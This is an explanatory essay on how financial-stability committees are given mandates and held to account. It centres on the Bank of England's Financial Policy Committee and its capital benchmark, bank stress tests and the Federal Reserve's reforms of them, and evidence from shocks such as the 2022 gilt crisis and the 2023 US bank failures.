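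In practice, tolerance for crises is more than a single number. A country might insist that payments never stop but accept a few months in which new loans are scarce. The standard doesn't require every bank to survive, because services can also continue if the authorities revive a failed bank at its creditors' expense or if new firms can quickly take its place. The standard should also cover anyone who can erode the financial system's shared resilience. Tucker asks why investment funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell aren't subject to rules like those for banks, which do much the same thing.

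This narrower task meets the conditions for delegation better than the broad version does, because elected politicians settle the previously unsettled preference and officials have a definite standard to keep to. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has since built a working version around its stress tests.

The political approval is the weak point. Tucker wants governments to agree on a common minimum standard because a collapse in one country hurts others, and the closest thing to one is the Basel III accord on bank capital. In the EU, ministers and the European Parliament put the accord into law. In the United States, regulators wrote the rules themselves, and political approval came only indirectly, when the G20's leaders endorsed the accord in Seoul in November 2010. That mandate is weak, and Tucker says the tolerance for crises behind such rules has tended to be implicit,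 so the leaders approved a level of risk that nobody had spelled out to them.

### Should a minister lead the committee?

Once politicians have approved a standard, somebody has to apply it to banks, insurers and funds. Tucker compares a committee headed by an elected minister with an independent authority whose members might include the heads of other regulators. Under either design, he wants the body's decisions to bind those regulators, because otherwise each could quietly soften the standard for its own industry.

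Tucker prefers the independent authority because the standard is applied after it is set. A minister who approved a strict standard after a crash would face the commitment problem each time the committee had to apply it in a boom. If the minister leads the committee, the standard can weaken a little with each decision without anyone voting to change it. Tucker regards independence as essential for adjustments during a boom. He is less certain about the basic rules, and would let each country decide whether the authority has the final say or publishes conclusions that politicians can veto.

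Demekas thinks the finance ministry is probably best placed to chair the committee, because taxpayers may have to pay for a crisis and somebody must answer for the largest decisions. He adds that the British model "also works well". In his scheme, politicians define the objective, decide how much risk to accept, divide responsibilities between agencies and oversee the list of tools. The agencies do the analysis and operate the tools independently. This is quite close to Tucker's division of labour, and their dispute is over who should chair.

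The evidence does not settle whether a minister or an independent official should run the committee. Tucker's reasoning about slippage is plausible, but it predicts that finance ministries will be reluctant to use their tools in good times, and Edge and Liang's early finding on the countercyclical buffer suggests otherwise. A minister who ran the committee would at least be easy to blame, whereas people can blame an independent chair only if they know what the committee had promised.

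### The missing model

Tucker's standard reduces the difficulty Barwell identified but does not remove it. The agency no longer has to score every boom, but it still needs to know how losses spread and how large they may be, which is a large part of the model Barwell says is missing. The tolerance for crises is part of the missing loss function. Tucker does not claim to have either the model or the loss function. He argues that existing rules already rest on guesses about both, and that officials should state those guesses openly so that others can dispute them.

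In *In search of a macroprudential loss function*, Barwell (2026) still finds no loss function, no adequate model and no agreement on whether committees should smooth out credit as well as build resilience. He explains that the first committees could act anyway because they knew after the crisis that banks needed to be much stronger, and they could build resilience without a loss function as long as they did not behave like "resilience nutters". Now that they have built it, they have to decide whether to increase it further, stop or reduce it, and what they knew after the crisis no longer helps them choose. Barwell expects agreement on a loss function to take decades.

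In 2021 the scientific committee that advises the ESRB proposed growth-at-risk, a numerical measure of how badly the economy might do if things go wrong. If there is one chance in twenty that the economy will shrink by 3 per cent or more next year, growth-at-risk is minus 3 per cent. A legislature could in principle set a target for this measure. But the simplest version of the committee's model assumes that growth follows a bell curve, which is awkward for a policy concerned with rare disasters. It also assumes a particular form for society's preferences, which is what is in dispute.

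Demekas suggests two ways to manage without a perfect measure. Officials can choose an imperfect one and announce an arbitrary level of tolerance. The US Federal Reserve did something like this for its 2013 stress tests, when it defined a severe recession as a rise in unemployment of three to five percentage points, or to at least 10 per cent if that was higher. He warns that a system built to survive one kind of shock may give false comfort about others. Alternatively, a parliament, an independent council or the International Monetary Fund can regularly make the authority explain and defend its decisions, in the hope of reaching a common view of acceptable risk. He recommends using both. The second is less exact, but it lets outsiders raise dangers that the test omits.

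### Many rule-makers instead of one

Other critics reject the idea of a single authority. *Governing the banking system* (Salter and Tarko, 2018) objects that both microprudential and macroprudential policy assume one regulator, and that its officials have incentives of their own and know too little about such a complex system. The paper draws on the study of polycentric governance, in which many separate centres of decision-making set rules for their own members. Elinor Ostrom, the leading figure in this field, studied how communities look after shared resources. The paper uses her principles to ask when a banking system could discover rules that align private incentives with stability.

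Two years earlier, Tucker had started from the same kind of shared resource and reached the opposite conclusion. Ostrom's successful groups had clear boundaries, and their members helped make the rules and monitored each other. Tucker accepts that finance had such groups about a century ago, including the New York clearing house, an association of banks, and the small circle of firms in London's money markets, which the Bank of England watched over. He thinks modern finance is too scattered and varied for this kind of self-policing. Much of the cost of a banking collapse also falls on people outside the banks, whereas villagers who overgraze their own pasture go hungry themselves.

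In one example he gives, from the late 1980s, the Bank of England proposed a safer system for large payments between banks, and the big banks resisted. A few months later one of them, Midland Bank, got into difficulty, and the others said the proposal was a good idea after all. This is a single anecdote from a former Bank official, but it illustrates how firms can undervalue a shared protection until they are frightened.

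Salter and Tarko's point about knowledge is harder to answer. A single authority that applies a resilience standard needs an accurate understanding of the whole system, and if Barwell is right, it does not have one. Several rule-makers trying different approaches might learn faster, and one mistaken model would do less damage. The rule-makers would still need some way to protect the builder from the first example, who owns no bonds, belongs to no bankers' association and cannot renew a loan.

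Tucker does find Ostrom's principles useful for national regulators, who are few, meet repeatedly and know that they depend on each other. They too have something to hide, because each is tempted to go easy on its own country's banks while relying on the others to keep the system stable. Tucker thinks this temptation led the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on minimum standards, to have its members review how faithfully each country has put those standards into its own rules.

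## How did the Bank of England's committee make a vague objective testable?

Parliament gave the Financial Policy Committee much the same job that Tucker describes, but did not set a standard for how much resilience is enough. Section 9C of the *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the committee to identify, monitor and act against systemic risks in order to protect and enhance the resilience of the British financial system. It mentions some likely sources of risk, such as connections between firms and unsustainable growth in debt, and covers risks that start abroad.

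Under section 9C, the committee has no authority to act in a way that would, "in its opinion", be likely to do significant harm to the financial sector's capacity to help the economy grow in the medium or long term. For example, if the committee made banks fund every loan with shareholders' money, banks would almost never fail, but many businesses could no longer afford to borrow. A committee that expected this result could not lawfully make the rule. But the committee itself judges whether it has reached the limit, so a bank that thinks the rules are harming growth would find it hard to show that the committee had exceeded its powers.

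The Financial Policy Committee's secondary objective, after financial stability, is to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. In *The crucial role of financial stability in a central bank's policy strategy*, Kroszner, an outside member of the committee, traces this pairing of objectives to the Bank's arrangements for interest rates. But the committee has no equivalent of the inflation target. In *Financial stability and growth*, Hall (2025), another outside member, describes its mandate as a balance between efficiency and resilience. He adds that the committee must also strike a balance between how well firms protect themselves and how far they can rely on public backstops.

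### Why not "survive another 2008"?

The committee decided against a fixed target, such as the obvious one that the financial system must be able to survive a repeat of 2008. Voters would understand that target, and most of them remember why it matters.

The damage in 2008 depended partly on how weak the banks were. British banks had too little capital, so they cut their lending when losses came, and this deepened the recession that was causing the losses. If banks were stronger, the same initial shock would cause a milder recession. "Another 2008" could therefore mean either the same shock or the same recession, and the two would require very different amounts of capital.

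The danger also changes over time. Losses could be worse than in 2008 after a long boom, but would probably be much smaller in a quiet year. Requiring banks to always hold enough capital for the worst moment would make loans more expensive in all the other years. A fixed target also ignores cost, which section 9C obliges the committee to consider. Demekas also warns that preparing for one kind of shock can create false confidence about others.

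Still, the committee gave up something valuable when it decided against a fixed target, because it is much easier for outsiders to judge whether a system would survive a particular disaster than whether a committee has struck a reasonable balance. The rest of the British arrangement is meant to let them judge that balance.

### Reasons that outsiders can check

In 2019 Alex Brazier, then a member of the committee and the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, described the arrangement as having three parts. Parliament writes society's preferences into law, as it did in section 9C. The committee publishes a policy statement for each of its powers, with an analysis of costs and benefits. The government then challenges the committee in public every year.

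The Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital buffer* shows how specific such a policy statement can be. The committee has revised it several times. Under the current policy, which the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) summarises, the committee sets the buffer at about 2 per cent when risks are neither high nor low. It may raise the buffer if, for example, many more households are struggling with debt payments, lenders are relaxing their standards, or house prices are rising faster than the economy can justify. It will cut the buffer, to zero if necessary, when it expects losses that might otherwise make banks stop lending, as it did after the Brexit referendum in 2016 and in the pandemic in 2020.

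The buffer's normal rate used to be about 1 per cent. In 2019 the committee checked its indicators against the years before the financial crisis and found that many had not signalled trouble until 2004 or later. Banks normally get 12 months to meet an increase, so a committee that started from 1 per cent would probably have acted too late. The committee estimated that the buffer would have needed to reach between 3.5 and 5 per cent by 2007. It could correct the normal rate only because it had committed itself to particular indicators that it could test against history.

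But the committee does not have to act on any indicator. It looks at all of them and makes a judgement. A critic can ask why household debt rose while the buffer stayed the same, and the committee will have to give some answer, but the critic cannot show that it broke a rule.

The government challenges the committee mainly through the remit letter. The Chancellor also uses the letter to specify the government's economic policy, as HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2020) explains, and so fills in the committee's second objective. The committee answered the November 2025 letter in writing on 19 December, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *BoE response to HMT's remit and recommendations for 2025/26*.

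The Governor and the Chancellor also meet to discuss the Bank's financial stability reports, and the Treasury publishes a record. HM Treasury's *Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2016), published in March, covers a meeting on 27 January where they discussed the committee's new view of how much capital banks need. HM Treasury's *Meeting minutes* (2025) appeared eight weeks after the meeting it describes. Delays like these make the meetings less useful as a public challenge.

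The committee also publishes a record of its meetings. When it uses its powers, it must explain its reasons and why it thinks its actions are compatible with its duties, as the Bank of England notes in its stability report. The Bank's governing board, the court of directors, must keep the committee's procedures under review. Members of the public can talk to Bank officials about the economy at citizens' panels, which may help officials learn what people worry about but have no vote on policy.

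Members of the committee also appear before MPs. According to GRIP's *No trade-off between financial stability and economic growth, BoE governor tells MPs*, the Governor, Andrew Bailey, told them that stability is the foundation of growth and there can be no trade-off between the two. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's own method, which weighs extra safety against more expensive loans. Perhaps he meant that crises do so much harm that a reasonable amount of safety, which the method is meant to determine, leaves the economy better off even if loans are more expensive.

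### What goes into the calculation

The committee's most important number is its benchmark for the combined Tier 1 capital ratio of the major banks. Tier 1 capital is a bank's highest-quality loss-absorbing funding, mostly shareholders' money, which the bank never has to repay. The ratio divides this capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. At the end of 2014, British banks' risk-weighted assets were about 37 per cent of their total assets, so a typical bank with a Tier 1 ratio of 10 per cent had about £3.70 of Tier 1 capital for every £100 of assets.

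The committee based its benchmark on *Measuring the macroeconomic costs and benefits of higher UK bank capital requirements* (Brooke, Bush and colleagues, 2015), a paper by eight of the Bank's economists. The paper defines the benefit of extra capital as the fall in the yearly chance of a crisis multiplied by what a crisis costs. The cost of extra capital is the output that the country loses because loans become more expensive. The best capital ratio is the one at which the benefit exceeds the cost by the most.

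The chance of a crisis is the hardest part to estimate, and Brooke and colleagues built two models of it. In the first, they simulated British-sized banks suffering losses drawn at random from those of 185 banks in 22 advanced economies since 1993. They counted a crisis whenever restoring the banks' capital to the legal minimum would cost more than 3 per cent of GDP. They left out Greek banks and the large American government-sponsored mortgage companies, which accounted for many of the worst losses, because they judged that Britain has nothing comparable. In the second, they compared the capital of whole banking systems since 1980 with the crises that followed. This sample contained only 23 crises, 16 of them in 2007 or later.

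The two models gave very different estimates of the chance of a crisis in normal times. At a Tier 1 ratio of 8 per cent, the simulation put it at 0.5 per cent a year, or once in 200 years, and the historical model put it at 1.8 per cent. Advanced economies have had a crisis about once every 25 years, so the economists scaled up the simulation to match that record at low levels of capital, then averaged it with the historical model. They cut the result by a little under a third because Britain and other countries were introducing resolution regimes, legal arrangements for making a failed bank's creditors bear its losses so that the bank can keep operating without public money. Creditors who expect to bear those losses should watch the bank more carefully.

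These are the chances they arrived at:

| Tier 1 ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis in normal times | Yearly chance at the peak of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 11% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 14% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 16% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Estimating the cost of a crisis also takes judgement. In 2015 British output was still about 10 per cent below its pre-2008 trend, but the economists counted only the extra loss that comes with a banking crisis, because countries without one had also had recessions. Six years later, this extra loss was about 4 per cent of output in a typical advanced economy, but only 1 to 2 per cent in places that repaired their banks quickly, such as the Nordic countries in the 1990s. The economists assumed that Britain's resolution regime would let it do as well as those places, and that some of the loss would be permanent. Adding up the lost output, with less weight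 on distant years, they put the cost of a future crisis at 43 per cent of one year's GDP.

On the other side of the formula, shareholders expected a return about 10 percentage points higher than the interest banks paid on their debt, so a bank that had to use more of shareholders' money would try to charge more for loans. Safer banks can raise money a little more cheaply, which offsets about half of the increase. Brooke and colleagues estimated that one extra point on the Tier 1 ratio would raise loan rates by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points, or £50 to £100 a year on a £100,000 loan. Some firms would then invest less, and the country would lose 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of GDP every year.

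### Weighing the two sides

Anyone can use these figures to compare the benefit of extra capital with its cost. Raising the capital ratio from 8 to 11 per cent in normal times lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.3 percentage points. A crisis costs 43 per cent of GDP, so this saves about 0.13 per cent of GDP a year on average. The extra capital costs between 0.03 and 0.15 per cent of GDP a year, so it is worth having unless the true cost is near the top of that range.

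Raising bank capital from 11 to 14 per cent lowers the chance of a crisis by only another 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 0.04 per cent of GDP a year. The cost is the same as before, so this step is worthwhile only if more expensive loans do very little harm. The argument for the countercyclical buffer is that the same step at the peak of a boom lowers the chance by 0.7 points and saves about 0.3 per cent of GDP, at least twice what it costs.

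The calculation is rough because the published probabilities are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, but its result is close to the economists'. They found that the best ratio for normal times was between 10 and 14 per cent.

They also showed how much the answer depended on their assumptions. The best range would fall to between 7 and 11 per cent if the harm from a crisis were temporary, or if banks did lasting damage while adjusting to the new rules, for instance by suddenly cutting loans to small firms. It would rise to between 15 and 19 per cent if the resolution regime did not work. A reader who distrusts any of these judgements can see roughly how much it affects the result.

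### From 11 to 13.5 per cent

The committee made its decision in late November 2015, according to the record published on 9 December (Bank of England, 2015). It chose 11 per cent, then added 2.5 points because the official risk weights missed some dangers, such as deficits in banks' pension funds (Bank of England, *Supplement to the December 2015 Financial Stability Report*, 2015). That made 13.5 per cent as banks actually measured their ratios, only half a point more than the 13 per cent they already had. The committee later included another half-point for the normal level of the countercyclical buffer and called its benchmark 14 per cent, which it lowered to about 13 per cent in December 2025 (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2025).

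An earlier study for the Basel Committee had pointed to about 18 per cent. The British committee gave three reasons for choosing a much lower figure: the resolution regime, better supervision together with the separation of ordinary banking from investment banking, and its own plan to use the countercyclical buffer actively. The resolution regime accounted for about 5 percentage points of the difference, or some £95 billion of capital across the major banks.

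That was a large reduction to base on an unfinished system. Since then the large banks have issued the debt that the regime needs, and in 2023 the authorities successfully resolved the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank. The Bank of England thinks this progress vindicates the judgement. But the British arm was small, and its failure can't show what would happen if several large banks got into trouble in the same month.

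The economists' range already allowed for the resolution regime, and it applied to normal times, leaving booms to the countercyclical buffer. These two reasons explain why the range was lower than the Basel estimate, but they do little to explain why the committee, using its own judgement, picked a point near the bottom of the range.

### A recession on paper

Few people outside banking could say whether a Tier 1 ratio of 13.5 per cent is high or low. The committee also expresses its standard as a recession that banks must be able to survive while continuing to lend. In Brazier's 2019 account, unemployment in this recession rose above 9 per cent, output fell by nearly 5 per cent and house prices fell by a third. To withstand it, banks needed capital equivalent to a ratio of about 13.5 per cent. The ratio is a benchmark for normal times, whereas the stress test varies with current risks, so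 neither follows mechanically from the other.

Bank of England staff write the test's scenario, guided by the committee and the board of the Prudential Regulation Authority. All the major banks face the same scenario at the same time. Each works out what would happen to its income and loans, and Bank of England staff check the answers and can change them. Suppose a family has borrowed £160,000 to buy a home worth £200,000. In the 2019 scenario, the home's value falls to about £133,000. If the owners lose their jobs and cannot pay, the bank sells the house and loses about £27,000, plus its legal costs. The banks do similar calculations for all their mortgages, credit cards, company loans and trading.

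An invented example shows how the Bank decides whether a bank passes. The bank begins with £28 billion of Tier 1 capital and £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14 per cent. Over the recession it loses £14 billion on bad loans and earns £6 billion from the rest of its business, so its capital falls to £20 billion. Its surviving loans also look riskier, so its risk-weighted assets grow to £230 billion. The ratio falls to a low of 8.7 per cent. The Bank compares this low point with a pass mark called the hurdle rate. If the hurdle rate is 8 per cent, the bank passes.

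The hurdle is well below the ratio the bank started with. The committee wanted about half of the required capital to be buffers, which banks can use up in bad times, and the rest to be a hard minimum. A test that failed every bank whose ratio fell would defeat the purpose of the buffers.

The scenario also assumes that banks keep lending to customers who can repay. Without this condition, the invented bank could improve its result by refusing new loans. If it shrank its risk-weighted assets back to £200 billion, its lowest ratio would be 10 per cent instead of 8.7, but the builder who needed to renew a loan would be out of business. The committee's objective is to keep services going, so the test has to rule this out. Banks may not keep lending this way in a real recession. In the pandemic they were reluctant to use buffers that the authorities had not formally released.

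The Bank publishes each bank's result. The Prudential Regulation Authority uses the results to help set an extra buffer for each bank, while the committee looks at the banks together. If their buffers would not absorb the losses without a damaging cut in lending, the committee may raise the countercyclical buffer but does not have to.

Technical choices can change the standard without anyone announcing a new one. The international accounting rule IFRS 9 makes banks record expected losses earlier, which lowers their capital ratios at the worst point of the stress test. Banks complained that this would force them to hold more capital for no good reason. The Bank of England changed the test to prevent this and intends to keep the changes. Its reasoning may well be sound, and it explained the changes publicly, but only specialists could judge whether the new test is as hard as the old one. The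 Bank also decided to run its main test every other year instead of annually.

### Who chose the number?

This arrangement partly answers Barwell's complaint that policymakers have neither a model nor a loss function. Brooke and colleagues supplied a rough model and a loss function, though they did not call it that. They measured the harm of a crisis only by the output lost, giving no extra weight to society's dread of crises.

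Parliament did not choose this way of scoring a crisis. Section 9C forbids the committee to do significant harm to growth, but it does not require the level of capital that maximises growth. On the 2015 figures, raising capital from 11 to 14 per cent would have cost at most 0.15 per cent of GDP a year. A committee more afraid of crises could reasonably have called that insignificant and chosen 14, while one with more faith in the resolution regime might have chosen 10, and the law would probably have allowed either.

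Outside economists mostly favour more capital than the committee does. Bank staff found 14 studies published since 2015 that estimate the best level, and none of the estimates is clearly below the committee's figure. The highest, for Sweden, is between 25 and 60 per cent. A more recent Bank staff paper, *The economic effects of changes to bank capital regulation* (D'Amario, De-Ramon and Francis, 2026), found that higher requirements have negligible long-run costs in Britain, which would favour a higher ratio. But it also found that banks respond mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets instead of raising new capital, so borrowers may have a harder time while banks adjust. The paper does not bind the committee.

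The calculation also leaves out the harm a British crisis would do in other countries. Brooke and colleagues acknowledge that this harm could be large because Britain's financial system is so closely connected to the rest of the world. Including it would raise the best ratio. Whether British borrowers should pay more for loans to protect foreigners is the sort of choice Tucker would leave to elected politicians.

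The same is true of the standard itself. The Chancellor discussed the benchmark with the Governor two months after the committee settled on it, but no elected official had to agree to the benchmark. Because the reasoning is public, a Chancellor who disagreed could see which assumption to challenge. A remit letter could also state how rare a crisis should be, and the committee would then have to adopt that tolerance or explain in writing why it would not.

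## Can anyone tell whether such a committee is doing its job?

The Bank of England's economists have estimated the yearly chance of a banking crisis, but nobody can observe that chance. Outsiders can see only whether a crisis has happened, and in most years none has. A committee that has made crises much rarer may have the same record for decades as one that has achieved nothing.

### What quiet years prove

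Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 1 per cent chance of a crisis each year under a good regime and a 4 per cent chance under a bad one. If one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of ten years without a crisis is 0.90 under the good regime (0.99 to the tenth power) and 0.66 under the bad one. Ten quiet years therefore favour the good regime by only 1.36 to 1 (0.90 divided by 0.66). Someone who initially thought the two regimes equally likely should now be about 58 per cent confident that the country has the good one.

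| Years without a crisis | Probability under the good regime | Probability under the bad regime | Odds in favour of the good regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.36 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 97 | 0.38 | 0.02 | about 20 to 1 |

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 97 years without a crisis. Even under the good regime, the chance of going that long without one is only 38 per cent, so a crisis would probably come sooner. A single crisis would not be decisive either. The chance of exactly one in ten years is 9 per cent under the good regime and 28 per cent under the bad one, which favours the bad regime by about 3 to 1.

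Real regimes may differ by much less. Brooke and colleagues estimated that raising banks' Tier 1 ratio from 8 to 14 per cent would cut the yearly chance of a crisis from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent. At those rates, an observer would need more than 700 years without a crisis to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. The British committee has had its statutory powers for 13 years.

Pooling evidence across countries helps less than the number of countries suggests, because crises tend to hit many countries at once. Most of the crises in the Bank economists' historical sample came in 2007 or later. Five years without a crisis in twenty closely connected countries with similar committees are therefore closer to five years of independent evidence than to a hundred.

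### Simulated crises

A stress test avoids the wait for a crisis by simulating one. Nobody can fully check its models until a severe downturn arrives, and early tests did badly when a downturn came. Ireland's two largest banks passed an EU-wide test in July 2010. By November, the cost of supporting the country's banks had driven the Irish government to seek an international rescue. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next round in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test had measured Dexia's capital, but the bank ran short of funding.

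In an earlier failure in the United States, a government agency regularly tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, from 2002 and still considered them adequately capitalised in the summer of 2008. The government took them over that September. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the agency had not updated its model as mortgage lending changed, and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

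The pandemic did not show whether the models in the newer tests were too harsh, because governments supported households and firms on a scale that the Federal Reserve's 2020 scenario did not include. American unemployment passed 14 per cent in April 2020, well above the scenario's 10 per cent peak, yet banks lost far less than the test had projected.

Banks also adapt to tests, and safety tests of AI models have the same problem. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala of Columbia University found that banks' projected losses were almost perfectly correlated between the American tests of 2013 and 2014, so a bank could largely guess its next result from its last. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of one kind of company bond and knows that the scenario will cut the price of those bonds by 20 per cent, but the price of another kind by only 5 per cent. If it swaps one for the other before the test,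 its projected loss falls from £2 billion to £500 million. If the two kinds are in fact equally risky, the bank is no safer, but it may now be free to pay more to its shareholders.

Regulators have known for years that disclosing how a test works can help firms game it. When the Federal Reserve reviewed its stress-testing programme, some respondents wanted more detail about its models, while others warned that too much detail would let firms reverse-engineer the test. American banks have a lot at stake because the result directly affects each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold against a downturn.

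### The Federal Reserve opens its test

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the stress test, and groups representing the large banks sued it that month, seeking more transparency and a say in the rules. In November 2025 it invited public comment on the models in a proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized that year's scenarios and froze the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that had been through public comment. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo, the final scenarios reduced the shocks to some securities and commodities.

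*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any other since the Federal Reserve reformed its testing regime in 2020. The banks may have been safer or the test may have been easier, and readers can't tell which from the headline result.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in more detail. Each year the Federal Reserve will take comments on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It expects the new rules to halve the yearly swings in required capital without materially changing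 the total. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the bigger loss will count.

There is a good case for openness. If a model is secret, outsiders cannot find mistakes in it that may cost a bank billions. Publishing a test also lets economists with no stake in the result judge whether it is severe enough.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, thinks they will weaken the stress test. He had already argued in February, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), that public comment on models would make the tests stagnate, and he cited the freeze on buffers at "outdated levels" as an example. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the plan for steadier requirements, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide" (Banking Dive).

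Barr's alternative would separate capital requirements from stress-test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), banks would hold standard buffers fixed by regulation, and supervisors could add more for particular firms. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that the proposal was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

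The experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr's worry about stagnation, though the new rules allow the Federal Reserve to change its models after taking comments. His alternative would keep the test more useful to outsiders. A bank has much less reason to arrange its holdings around a test that does not set its capital, so the result would better reflect its real condition. The drawback is that the buffers would depend less on the latest evidence about each bank.

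### Real shocks

Shocks short of a full crisis are more common than crises, and each one tests some part of the system. On 11 March 2020 the British committee cut the countercyclical buffer from 1 per cent to zero and dropped a planned rise to 2 per cent. The Bank estimated that this would let banks lend up to £190 billion more. In the speech *Picking what matters*, Benjamin (2025), a senior Bank official, cites the pandemic as evidence that reform worked, because banks kept lending and gave struggling mortgage holders some relief.

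Banks kept lending, but the government was guaranteeing many of the loans and paying much of the wage bill of firms that had closed. Nobody can say how much lending would have fallen if the committee had left the buffer alone. Banks were reluctant to use buffers the authorities had not formally released, which is better evidence and suggests that the release itself mattered. The United States had no such buffer to release, because the Federal Reserve had never raised its countercyclical buffer above zero.

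The same month also exposed weaknesses outside the banks. Although the banking system was strong, bond markets stopped working properly when investors rushed to turn even safe government bonds into cash, and central banks had to buy bonds on a huge scale.

In September 2022 the trouble came from British pension funds. Many had borrowed to buy more long-dated government bonds, known as gilts, as part of a strategy called liability-driven investment. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices fell sharply. Lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold gilts to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down again. According to the Bank, the interest rate on 30-year gilts rose more than twice as far in four days as in any similar period since 2000.

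The committee had identified this risk in 2018, when it examined borrowing outside the banks, including by these funds, and called for closer monitoring. But the funds were not ready for a shock of this size, and the committee could only make recommendations to the pensions regulator. On 28 September it recommended that the Bank step in, and the Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts. The Bank had bought about £19 billion when it stopped as planned in mid-October, and it had sold them all by January.

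A critic can say that the committee spotted a danger four years early and let it grow. A defender can reply that pensions were still paid, the purchases were small and the Bank was not left holding the bonds. Deciding between them is hard because nobody had said how large a shock these funds should survive. The committee set a standard in March 2023, recommending that they be able to withstand a rise in gilt rates of at least about 2.5 percentage points. The Bank has also created a facility to lend to pension funds, insurers and similar firms when the gilt market breaks down. Benjamin defends this mix of preparation and rescue, arguing that officials cannot predict every crisis and that building resilience to all of them would stifle growth.

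The American bank failures of 2023 began with an ordinary risk. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when the Federal Reserve raised rates. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later, and the authorities guaranteed all deposits at both. First Republic failed on 1 May.

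Stress tests gave no warning of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had grown too recently to have taken the Federal Reserve's annual test, and the 2022 scenario assumed a deep recession with very low interest rates, so it would not have exposed the problem anyway. The Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led, found that supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank and had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. It also cited the looser rules that followed a 2018 law as a cause. This was mostly a failure to supervise one firm, but the Financial Stability Oversight Council existed partly to notice when one firm's weakness was common to many. In October 2025 Barr still thought the rules on interest-rate risk needed more work (Xiao, 2025, *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed's Barr*).

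The most recent shock came in autumn 2026. That November, the Bank of England reported that weaknesses the committee had previously identified had amplified some of the market moves, but that gilt markets had functioned well and the British financial system had been resilient. This counts in the committee's favour, but the committee was assessing its own work, and the shock was far smaller than that of 2022.

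### Comparing countries

Researchers can also ask whether countries with better-designed committees behave differently. In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) studied 58 countries, of which 47 had a financial-stability committee by 2017, up from 12 before the crisis. They assessed whether each committee had a basis in legislation, a designated chair, a voting procedure, and either its own tools or the power to tell others to act or explain why they haven't. They rated only 13 committees as strong.

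They then used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to test how each arrangement affected whether a country had set its countercyclical buffer above zero. The model used data from 2015 to May 2019 and controlled for credit growth and other economic conditions. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, and their decisions responded more to credit growth, as they should if the buffer is meant to restrain booms. Committees with four or more member agencies did worse than a single agency with full authority, probably because more agencies are harder to coordinate.

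A country that suffered badly in 2008 might both create a strong committee and use its buffer, without the committee causing the buffer's use. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of bank rescues or the peak in bad loans, and the difference between strong and weak committees remained. They found no such difference in the extra capital that countries require of their largest banks. International rules leave officials little discretion there, so this fits the idea that a committee's design matters mainly where officials have discretion.

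The study measures whether countries acted, but Edge and Liang say they are "silent" on whether the actions were right. Only 14 countries had used the buffer. In the published version, credit growth strongly predicted use, but the gap between credit and its long-run trend, the indicator that international guidance recommends, did not. Either officials had found a better guide or they were ignoring a good one, and this evidence does not show which.

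Other research comes closer to measuring results by studying credit growth and house prices, which can be observed long before a crisis. Edge and Liang report that such studies generally find that macroprudential policies slow credit growth, more in emerging economies than in rich ones. But slower lending may not prevent a crisis, and Demekas quotes IMF researchers who conceded in 2019 that nobody had fully succeeded in measuring the effects of the various tools.

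### The pull towards doing nothing

Forty-four of the 58 countries had never used the buffer by May 2019. Some had no boom to restrain, but low observability also produces inaction bias, the tendency to leave a tool unused because the harm from using it is visible and the harm from not using it is hidden. A mortgage cap is a typical case because its losers are obvious and its beneficiaries don't know they benefited.

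The rarity of crises makes this worse. In the example, a country under the bad regime still has a 66 per cent chance of ten years without a crisis, so a committee that does nothing will probably look sensible for a decade. A committee that acts will probably also see ten quiet years, and its critics will say that the rule was unnecessary. Neither side can use the record to prove the other wrong.

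Loosening a rule, by contrast, brings the gains first. Barr warned in June 2026 that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could give the economy a credit "sugar high" with serious long-term consequences (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). The large American banks paid record sums to their shareholders after that summer's stress test, but any extra danger would show up only in a bad year.

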